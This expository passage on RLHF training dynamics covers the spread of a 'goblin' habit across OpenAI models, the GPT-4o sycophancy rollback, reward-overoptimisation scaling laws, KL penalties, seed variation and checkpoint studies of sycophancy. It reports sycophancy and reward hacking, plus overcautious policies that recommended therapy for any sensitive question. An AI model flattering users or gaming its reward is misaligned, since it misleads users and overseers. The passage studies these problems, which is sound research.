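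The account of GRPO after DPO may transfer least well to training with a learned reward model, which rarely gives two differently worded responses exactly the same score. A confident policy would therefore still receive a training signal, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify small differences in score, some of which would reflect errors in the reward model. The same order of stages might then push the model towards wording the reward model scores higher, whereas the rule-based reward left it nearly unchanged.

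### Why equal test scores don't guarantee equal training

A test measures how a model behaves with its current weights. If f(θ) is the model's score on some behaviour, a small gradient step on the next loss changes the score by approximately −η ∇f · g_B, where η is the learning rate and g_B is the gradient of that loss. Two checkpoints can have the same score but different values of ∇f or g_B, so the same training can change their scores by different amounts.

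Coarse tests are more likely to miss differences between models that show up after further training. Lu and colleagues had each model write its most probable response and counted how often it refused. On such a test, a model with log-odds of 0.5 in favour of refusing gives the same result as one with log-odds of 3. If DPO lowers both by 1, only the second will still refuse. Differences of this kind might account for part of the gap between the branches. If so, measuring the probability of refusal before DPO would have revealed them. The branches' similar scores on MMLU, a four-choice test of knowledge, were also uninformative, because both scored about 25% after DPO, which is what guessing would give.

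In the survey experiments, some of the Llama models that went through SFT, DPO and GRPO in either order finished close to neutral between the two parties. The researchers then trained each of these on 40 examples that favoured the side it leaned away from. On average, this flipped 50% of the relevant answers in models that had also been neutral after their first stage, 84% in those that had first leaned Republican and 26% in those that had first leaned Democratic. When the researchers used the prompt to instruct the models to give the other side's answer, the figures were 38%, 1% and 4% respectively, so the groups ranked differently. The groups contained only six to eleven models each, and they were loosely matched because "neutral" covered agreement scores from 0.4 to 0.6. Even so, a model's final score was a poor guide to how easily it would change.

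Test scores can help developers choose a checkpoint. Among Acikgoz and colleagues' distilled models, the most accurate was also the best starting point for reinforcement learning. But the scores were misleading when the checkpoints had been prepared by different methods. A developer comparing such checkpoints could train each one briefly on the planned next stage and then test them again. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a model was last trained on alongside its scores.

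Such a trial has to measure more than the skill being trained. The web and safety branches learned to find common divisors at the same rate, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed that one lost almost three times as much refusal behaviour as the other.

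## A rewarded habit that spread through OpenAI's models

In late April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, had an instruction not to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI explained the instruction the next day, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI's explanation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traces a small verbal habit through several generations of commercial models.

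### Finding the reward

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

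The company did not find this especially alarming. Bogdanovici notes in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI published no absolute rates. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether the company should have been more concerned. A 175% rise could take a word from 1 in 100,000 responses to 2.75 in 100,000, or from 1 in 100 to 2.75 in 100.

Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found where most of them came from. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

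The prompt explains part of this, but mentions had also been rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

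Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins merely turned up in easier tasks. But the comparison doesn't show that the reward favoured the word itself, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. A direct test would replace "goblin" with a plain word in recorded responses and score them again. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, the size of the difference in scores, or the number of datasets. If there were only 21 datasets, a reward unaffected by goblins would produce a result at least this lopsided in about one audit in 75.

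But the habit could have grown even if the reward did not favour the word itself. If goblins appear mostly in playful responses, training that makes responses more playful will also make goblins more common.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

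Changes to weights that both conditions share would produce this pattern. Suppose the log-odds of mentioning a goblin are u without the Nerdy prompt and u + v with it. Before training, the model mentions goblins in 0.01% of ordinary responses and 1% of Nerdy ones. If training raises u by 2.3, the odds grow tenfold in both conditions, and the rates become about 0.1% and 9%. If training raises only v, the ordinary rate stays at 0.01%. The Nerdy reward could not discourage the spread because it was applied only to responses written with the prompt.

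The evidence for this transfer is good but incomplete. Something else in the same run might have raised both rates, and only a second run without the Nerdy reward could rule that out.

Mentions rose much less evenly in actual use. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. The two models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't contradict the equal rise within training. Still, the habit seems to have appeared more readily when the prompt invited a similar tone.

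Researchers have reported similar leaks in models they trained themselves. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies models that either reason at length or answer directly, depending on the prompt. Reinforcement learning on direct answers made them longer and more like the reasoning mode's output, with more words such as "wait". This behaviour spread from the reasoning mode into the condition being rewarded, whereas the goblin habit spread out of the condition where it was rewarded. In both cases, the two conditions share weights.

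*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to limit harmful behaviour to prompts containing a special token. The models could still produce the behaviour without the token. English synonyms for the token often triggered it too, but how strongly varied widely across random seeds. Rerunning OpenAI's training with the same Nerdy reward might therefore have spread the goblin habit more widely, or hardly at all.

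### Why retiring the personality was not enough

OpenAI reuses some of the responses its models write during reinforcement learning as SFT examples. A goblin mentioned in a high-scoring response can therefore end up in another model's training data. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

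A model trained on such examples can pick up the habit even if rewards no longer favour it. Suppose 2% of a model's responses mention a creature, and engineers keep 75% of those responses but only 50% of the others, because the creature responses tend to score higher. Creatures then appear in 3% of the SFT data. If the next model matches that rate and engineers select its responses in the same way, creatures will appear in 4.4% of the next dataset. This process is simpler than the feedback between policy and reward model in iterated RLHF, since the reward model never has to change.

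Reusing a response as training data can also separate it from the prompt that produced it. If the dataset stores the response without the Nerdy prompt, the model learns the habit during SFT as part of its ordinary style. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompts.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a deliberate version of this step. The researchers sampled 10,000 user messages from a public SFT dataset and had a four-billion-parameter Qwen model answer them. The system prompt contained the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an instruction to include a goblin. The researchers kept only the responses that complied, as training data for instilling the habit. One response, to a user asking for the time in Perth, begins with ancient goblin wisdom.

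OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. The weights had not changed, but users could no longer select the prompt that brought out the habit most strongly. If former Nerdy users then got responses like everyone else's, the published shares imply that mentions fell by about two thirds.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet OpenAI says it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added the instruction that Wired later reported.

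| What carried the habit | What it passed on | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Higher scores for Nerdy responses that mentioned creatures | Removed it from later training |
| Policy weights | A tendency to mention creatures with or without the Nerdy prompt | Retired the prompt for GPT-5.4 and added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex |
| Stored SFT data | Examples containing creature words, which GPT-5.5 learned from | Filtered such examples from later training |

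It is unclear how much each of these contributed to the habit in GPT-5.5. If the model's reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward, it could have learned the habit anew even if its SFT data was clean. OpenAI doesn't rule this out. To show path dependence in the strict sense, OpenAI would have to train two copies of GPT-5.5 with the same rewards, one on the original SFT data and one on filtered data.

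PC Gamer calls the Codex instruction a "band aid solution". That is fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without it. The changes to the reward and the data address the suspected cause, but only for later models. Bogdanovici expects another stylistic marker to replace the goblins. This could happen if a new reward for playfulness happens to favour some other word, since a filter removes only the words on its list.

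### The GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation.

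OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals help determine how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to improve the use of memory and bring in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

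A joint effect of this kind needs no complicated interaction. Suppose the primary reward puts a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the total by 0.4 points in favour of flattery. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the exact solution gives these results:

| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | Probability of the flattering answer |
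|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 0.25% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 12% |
| All three | −0.2 | 88% |

Testing each change alone would produce one flattering answer in 400, which is easy to overlook. The effects on the reward add up, but the probability of a flattering answer changes abruptly once the total approaches zero. The real changes were not all reward signals, so this example only illustrates how separate tests can mislead.

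OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch but did not catch its sycophancy. None of the deployment evaluations measured it. A trial with a small number of users went well, but the measures for such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that learns to win approval by flattery will tend to do well in both training and these trials. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like it.

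The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt in response to the model's behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The earlier checkpoint had never been through the update, so restoring it reversed every change to the weights without engineers needing to know which change was responsible.

The goblin habit was harder to undo by restoring an earlier model, because GPT-5.4 had it too. Going back to GPT-5.4 from GPT-5.5 would have kept the habit and lost whatever else had improved. Restoring a checkpoint also leaves stored data unchanged. If developers later train on conversations or ratings collected from a withdrawn model, the new model can pick up the old one's habits.

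The GPT-4o case is also a weaker example of path dependence, because the update changed the training objective. It shows that people can choose every component of a reward and still misjudge the result. To test the explanation, OpenAI would need to train models with each of the eight combinations of the three named changes, using several random seeds per combination, and measure how sycophantic each model is. It has not published such an experiment.

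### Tracing a habit and predicting one

*Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how hard the goblin habit was to find from outside OpenAI. It reports about an hour of tests on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, done before OpenAI published its explanation. GPT-5.5 with no system prompt said "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G. It also never mentioned a goblin when asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post concluded that the evidence counted against RLHF as the cause, and leaned towards the explanation that coding personas sometimes bring out a weak state.

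The test was too weak to support that conclusion. If 5% of responses to a prompt mention goblins, ten samples will contain none 60% of the time. The questions were also poorly suited to revealing the habit, which appeared in metaphors, mostly in playful conversation. One commenter, who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and said they liked the goblins, reported seeing them every other turn.

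OpenAI could look inside the training process, and users and employees had already pointed out two words to look for. Its audit compared responses with and without those words. Without that clue, auditors would have to check every word and also look for habits that no single word reveals. If they checked 50,000 words and wrongly flagged 1%, they would have 500 false alarms to investigate. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing behaviour, but it has not shown that they can detect a harmful or unwanted habit before anyone notices it.

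Sycophancy should have been easier to catch. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and a suitable test of the combined model would probably have revealed the problem before launch. But testing an existing model is much easier than predicting its behaviour from the reward signals.

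## What can be predicted and measured without an exact solution

Nobody could have predicted goblins from a list of OpenAI's reward signals. Other features of an RLHF run are more regular, and the best-known example is the relationship between reward and KL divergence.

### Reward against distance

In 2022 Bai and colleagues plotted the reward model's score against the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and got a nearly straight line. Policies of different sizes gave roughly parallel lines when they were all trained and scored with the same reward model. The researchers suggested that a developer might measure the slope on a small policy and use it to forecast the reward of a larger one.

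They explained the line by looking at small changes. If a policy moves a small distance s from its starting point, its average reward changes in proportion to s. The KL divergence starts at zero and can't go below it, so it grows in proportion to s². Reward therefore grows with √KL. For the exact solution with a strong penalty, the slope is easy to work out. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the reference policy's responses, the reward rises by about σ²/β and the KL divergence is about σ²/(2β²), which gives

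gain ≈ σ √(2 · KL)

In the earlier three-response example with β = 1, this predicts a gain of 0.54, and the true gain is 0.62.

Most of the scores in those plots came from reward models, which the policy can learn to fool. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality, using a gold reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models with best-of-n or PPO and tracked the gold score. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

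best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b·log d)

where a and b take different values for each method and reward model. The a term gives an initial rise, and the b term pulls the curve down as overoptimisation sets in.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best, not by deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

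Setting the slopes to zero gives the point at which training should stop. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), and reinforcement learning at d = exp(a/b − 1). The second peak is much harder to forecast because it depends exponentially on a/b. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence (d²) of 4 and reinforcement learning at about 400. If the true b is 10% lower, the first peak moves to 4.9 and the second to about 980.

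The two methods differ partly because their KL divergence from the original policy grows at different rates. Best-of-n stays close to that policy, with divergence growing only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement is unrelated to reward, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation done by different methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the smaller reward model's score.

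Gao and colleagues also asked why the gold score falls. If the reward model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of any apparent gain from selecting for a high score would be noise (half of it, if quality and noise had equal variance). But the gold score would never fall. The decline must have another source, and they think it is mostly the reward model's errors on responses unlike its training data.

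The same formula predicts that iterated RLHF will have diminishing gains. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k with the same a and b, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than after a single round of distance d. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 b·d, but going from three to four adds only 0.29 b·d. Wolf and colleagues later found that most methods gained little after the third round, which is broadly consistent with this prediction, although retraining the reward model probably changes a and b.

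### How much preference data a policy can use

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they couldn't find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain is at most

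σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The K part uses the √KL line as an upper bound. The M part follows from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The most the policy can do is choose the best of these that suit the prompt, and the expected best of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N).

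The ceiling therefore rises slowly with more data. When p is one half, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.6σ to 5.0σ. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by fitting reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to the choices of a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. For the smallest reward model, the predicted √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, a log M curve 99.0%, and a √M curve 80.3%. These results clearly rule out √M but don't distinguish √(log M) from log M. With larger reward models and noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M.

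These tests used best-of-n and reweighted samples, and nobody has yet checked the formula on policies trained by reinforcement learning. For 300,000 comparisons, the formula's recommended limit would be around 13 nats, while some of Wolf and colleagues' policies moved more than 200. The limit would be a poor stopping rule for PPO, because so much of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes unrelated to reward.

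### Whether a KL penalty is just early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. When they plotted gold score against KL divergence, all the runs followed the same curve. A heavier penalty made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve, so it had the same effect as stopping the run early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but not the gold score. The researchers cautioned that this result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

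According to Lambert, a KL penalty is still the most common way to restrain a policy in RLHF as of 2026. Some later work supports the idea of a common curve. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm over a range of penalty strengths, on summarisation and assistant conversations. The two algorithms reached nearly the same reward at each KL divergence. That reward came from the reward model, though, so the result doesn't show that true quality would match.

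Other experiments have not followed the curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) restrains the policy according to where the reward model has training data, instead of by distance from the initial policy. The gold score kept rising at KL divergences where policies with an ordinary penalty had already overoptimised. How far a policy can safely move apparently depends on the direction.

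Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the comparison with early stopping more directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen models on general instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. This table gives win rates against reference answers. If a KL penalty did nothing beyond early stopping, the first two rows should be about equal.

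| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every size. Part of its advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers searched for the best strength of each restraint, while the unrestrained runs had no such setting to tune. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter result comes from more than one run of the pipeline. In a separate summarisation experiment with a gold reward model, reference resets reached higher gold scores than any fixed penalty strength at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues' equivalence therefore seems specific to their setup and perhaps to similar ones.

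The gradient penalty in the last row discourages the policy from settling where small changes in its weights would greatly change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward models tend to be wrong at such points. When they trained a model on mathematics with a weak language model as judge, the gradient grew as true accuracy collapsed. Developers can monitor the gradient without knowing the true reward, so a growing gradient could serve as a warning. This check could miss a reward model that overrates a broad class of responses, because the gradient there could stay small.

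*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the damage a bad reward can do but doesn't improve the reward itself.

### What a reward curve leaves out

Two policies can be at almost the same point on a plot of reward against KL divergence and still behave differently. In the algebra and geometry example, the exact solution and the unpenalised run that was stopped early have the same mean reward and similar KL divergences from the starting policy (0.79 and 0.86), but different mixtures of methods.

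Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. One policy's harmlessness score lay in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, which they read as a sign of over-optimisation for harmlessness. A developer can take such a score as a warning that training has gone too far, but can't tell from it that the answers keep recommending therapy.

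The laws are still useful for deciding how large a reward model to build or roughly when to stop training. But they can't be used to identify which behaviours produced the reward, and path dependence mostly concerns behaviour.

### The dispute over path dependence

The broad definition of path dependence quoted at the start comes from a forum post by Hebbar and Hubinger. They mostly took no position on how strong path dependence is in machine learning, and described what would follow if it were strong or weak.

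If path dependence is high, understanding a model requires studying the stages of its training. Properties that appear early tend to persist, so a safety check halfway through training is informative and an early correction can last. But a second laboratory that copies the training procedure with small changes may get a different model.

If path dependence is low, an analyst can ignore the path training took and ask which solutions training favours in general, much as one reasons from the exact solution. Laboratories with similar training recipes should then get similar models. But checks halfway through training are less useful, because the network could reorganise later and lose the properties they found.

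Each case combines a claim about whether repeated runs end in similar models with a claim about whether a half-trained model predicts its own final version. One claim could be true without the other, and Hebbar and Hubinger doubted that the two always go together. If a model picked up a habit at random in its last week of training, repeated runs would differ, and no earlier checkpoint would predict the habit.

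One commenter was willing to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because training results replicate so well. Some evidence from inside the networks supports this. Induction heads, small circuits that help a model continue patterns from earlier in the text, form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes.

Another commenter replied with the example of a small network trained on toy data. Training it without a regulariser (a term that keeps the weights small) gave one decision boundary. Training it with a regulariser for the first 100 steps and without one afterwards gave a different boundary, which lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. He added that even if only one in 10^15 random starts led to a different result, a simple intervention early in training might still produce that result. The first commenter agreed that this was probably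 possible but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference under normal training.

The disagreement was therefore largely about the word, but it has a practical side. Rerunning a recipe with new seeds shows how much the result varies under normal training, but not what a deliberate or accidental change to the recipe would do. Both matter for RLHF because developers often change their recipes.

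A third commenter suggested that path dependence is low for loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. The evidence on reward models fits this well. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy but usually disagreed about which of 64 summaries was best.

In the reply most relevant to RLHF, a reader expected the main safety-relevant path dependence to arise when a model's behaviour influences its own training data. That happens by default in reinforcement learning but not in training on fixed text. In an example from a later forum post, a model writes ten answers, and the only two correct ones happen to use British spelling. Training then reinforces British spelling along with correctness, later batches contain more of it, and the habit builds up. If half of all answers use British spelling, both correct ones will do so a quarter of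 the time.

This argument is sound within its limits, and the toy policies of Lochab and colleagues behave this way. Direct comparisons of seed variation are less clear. *SD-Search* (2026) trains three search-assisted models with five seeds each and describes SFT as generally more stable than reinforcement learning. But in its results, the standard deviation of average accuracy was 0.7 points for the SFT model and 0.8 for each of the two models trained by reinforcement learning, which is hardly a difference. Average accuracy, like loss, may be the wrong measure to use here.

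### Repeating a run with new seeds

The simplest way to measure the role of chance is to train several models with the same recipe. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how strongly a model's actions depend on its written reasoning. Three runs with a reward for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant, so a researcher with only one run could have reported either a positive or a negative result. Three runs with a reward for faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards.

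The significance tests went wrong because they treated test questions as the source of uncertainty. Adding questions makes the measurement of one model more precise, but doesn't help predict what the next run would produce. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) corrects for this by reducing each run to a single score before comparing conditions. It then uses a permutation test, which measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a gap at least as large. With five runs per condition, there are 252 ways to divide them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs per condition, it is 0.1, even if every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other.

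A small number of runs also gives a poor estimate of how much results vary between runs. If three runs have a standard deviation of one point and the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation goes from 0.5 to 6.3 points. Rare outcomes are even harder to measure. A habit that appears in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of five runs, and a researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

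This method is usually too expensive for a frontier model that a company trains once, because each repetition costs as much as the original run. Repeating only the last stage is cheaper. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with three seeds from one shared checkpoint and reports accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2%. The paper notes that these figures don't measure the variation of the full pipeline. If the earlier stages had gone differently, all three accuracies might have shifted together.

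The other option is to repeat the whole pipeline with a small model, as Ackermann and colleagues did at 1.5 billion parameters. The developer must then assume that variation in the small model resembles variation in the large one. The larger model's steadier coding accuracy in *Correctness vs Efficiency* is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence about habits.

### Following one model through its checkpoints

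Developers can find when a behaviour appeared by testing checkpoints saved during training, without repeating the training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models, ranging from early pretraining to release.

Each test began with a short moral account, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then stated an opinion, questioned the answer or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Yielding is how much more likely the model is to abandon the first verdict after an opinion or a question than after a neutral remark.

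The average amount of yielding to an opposing opinion was usually substantial before post-training began. In OLMo-3 7B, such an opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points after 2,000 steps of the next stage, which introduced instruction data. Across 29 models, this average changed by a median of 11 points between the base model and the released one, rising in some models and falling in others.

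Huang and Cai also used each earlier checkpoint to predict which questions the released model would yield on, across 240 accounts. Some verdicts flip easily even without pressure, so Huang and Cai first predicted as much as they could from each checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then measured what share of the remaining error the checkpoint's pattern of yielding removed. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement. The table gives the scores for two released versions of OLMo-3 7B.

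| Checkpoint used for the prediction | Instruct version | Think version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Best model trained another way from the same base | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Own SFT checkpoint | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Own DPO checkpoint | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Testing the base model would have shown that it yields to pressure, but almost nothing about where the released model would yield. Models trained from the same base can differ sharply on a single question. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, and from 49% to 60% in Meta's Instruct model, which was trained from the same Llama base.

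The exceptions are models that went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT. For five of these, the base model's score was between 0.33 and 0.94. So reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily greatly change a model's pattern of yielding, and in many of the other models the change came mostly with SFT and DPO.

Early checkpoints predicted little, as in Hebbar and Hubinger's low case, but models from the same base ended up different, as in their high case. The comparison with the high case is loose because the models also had different post-training data and objectives. Huang and Cai's confidence intervals cover the choice of questions but not repeated runs, so repeating OLMo's SFT and DPO with new seeds might or might not produce the same pattern.

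Late checkpoints can still help predict where a released model is sensitive to pressure. For Tülu-3, a 70-billion-parameter model, Huang and Cai listed the 20% of questions on which the DPO checkpoint was most sensitive, and 90% of them were also on the released model's list. A list from a model trained differently from the same base included 50% of the questions on the released model's list, and chance would give 20%. An auditor with little time could start from the DPO checkpoint's list. Its accuracy isn't surprising, because the reinforcement learning after DPO changed the pattern of sensitivity very little. A long final stage might make the list less reliable.

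Storing checkpoints costs little compared with training. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so a hundred checkpoints would need 200 terabytes. Testing them all costs more than storing them, and outsiders can test them only if the developer releases them. The main limitation is that checkpoints show when a change happened but not why. Data, objective and learning rate often change together between stages, and one training history isn't enough to separate their effects.

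### Branching from one checkpoint

To find a cause, an experimenter can copy a checkpoint, change one thing in one copy and train both. The copies have the same training history up to the fork, so any difference beyond seed variation must come from the change. Lu and colleagues used this design for their matched web and safety branches.

*PRIOR* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a seven-billion-parameter model on two different SFT datasets, then trains each version with the same reinforcement learning on three seeds. The averages were 69.6% and 67.5%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.1 points, and the same dataset led in every run. The starting point may also have affected how much the runs varied, but with three runs each, a ratio that large between the standard deviations would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

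Branching can also show how long an earlier stage keeps its influence. After SFT, the eleven Llama versions with different party leanings in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* ranged from 0% to 99% in how often they agreed with Democratic survey answers. Most of this difference remained after DPO on evenly mixed answers. The versions had the same base and the same DPO data, so the remaining difference came from SFT.

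However, the number of runs grows quickly. With eleven starting versions, five sequences of stages and eleven final mixtures, that experiment needed 605 final-stage runs for one model and one political divide, with one seed each. Even a small test of whether an effect acts through the policy's starting weights or through the reference policy takes four combinations, or 20 runs with five seeds each.

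A frontier developer can train a few branches if the fork comes late, because only the training after the fork has to be repeated. But every branch then inherits the same earlier history, so comparing them can't show what that history contributed. Forking a smaller model earlier avoids this problem, but the results may not hold for larger models. Lu and colleagues found that the gap between branches nearly vanished when the pretraining before the fork was long enough.

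### Tracing an output to its training examples

Influence estimates try to answer the same causal question without retraining. Suppose f is some measurement of the finished model, such as the log-odds that it mentions a goblin, and z is a training example with loss ℓ(z). If the model sits at the minimum of its total loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives there, giving z slightly more weight changes f at the rate

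−∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A large positive value means the example pushed the model towards goblins. Gauthier and colleagues' steering term uses the same formula to estimate how a response affects the next reward model.

The formula requires a well-defined minimum, and training of large networks normally stops before reaching one. A related condition failed even for Gauthier and colleagues' small reward model. An alternative method goes back through the saved checkpoints and adds up how much each update changed f at the time. This avoids H, but it counts only each example's direct effect.

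In reinforcement learning the indirect effect can be larger. The earlier model gives the right answer 1% of the time before training. SFT adds 2 to its log-odds, and after reinforcement learning it is right 59% of the time. Adding up the updates attributes 2 points of the gain in log-odds to SFT and 3 to reinforcement learning. But without SFT, reinforcement learning would have had almost no right answers to reinforce, and the model would have ended up right only 1.2% of the time. Removing SFT therefore lowers the final log-odds by 4.7, more than twice SFT's direct effect.

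In RLHF, a human comparison affects the policy only through the reward model. Estimating that effect requires tracing how the comparison changed the reward model's scores, and then how those scores changed every update that used them.

Estimating influence also takes a lot of compute. Each example has its own gradient, with one number for every weight in the model, so a developer has to narrow the search before starting. OpenAI's audit of the goblin habit began with two suspect words and compared rewards directly, which takes far less compute. An influence estimate is still a prediction until somebody retrains the model without the suspect examples, and for a frontier model that means repeating at least the training stage that used them.
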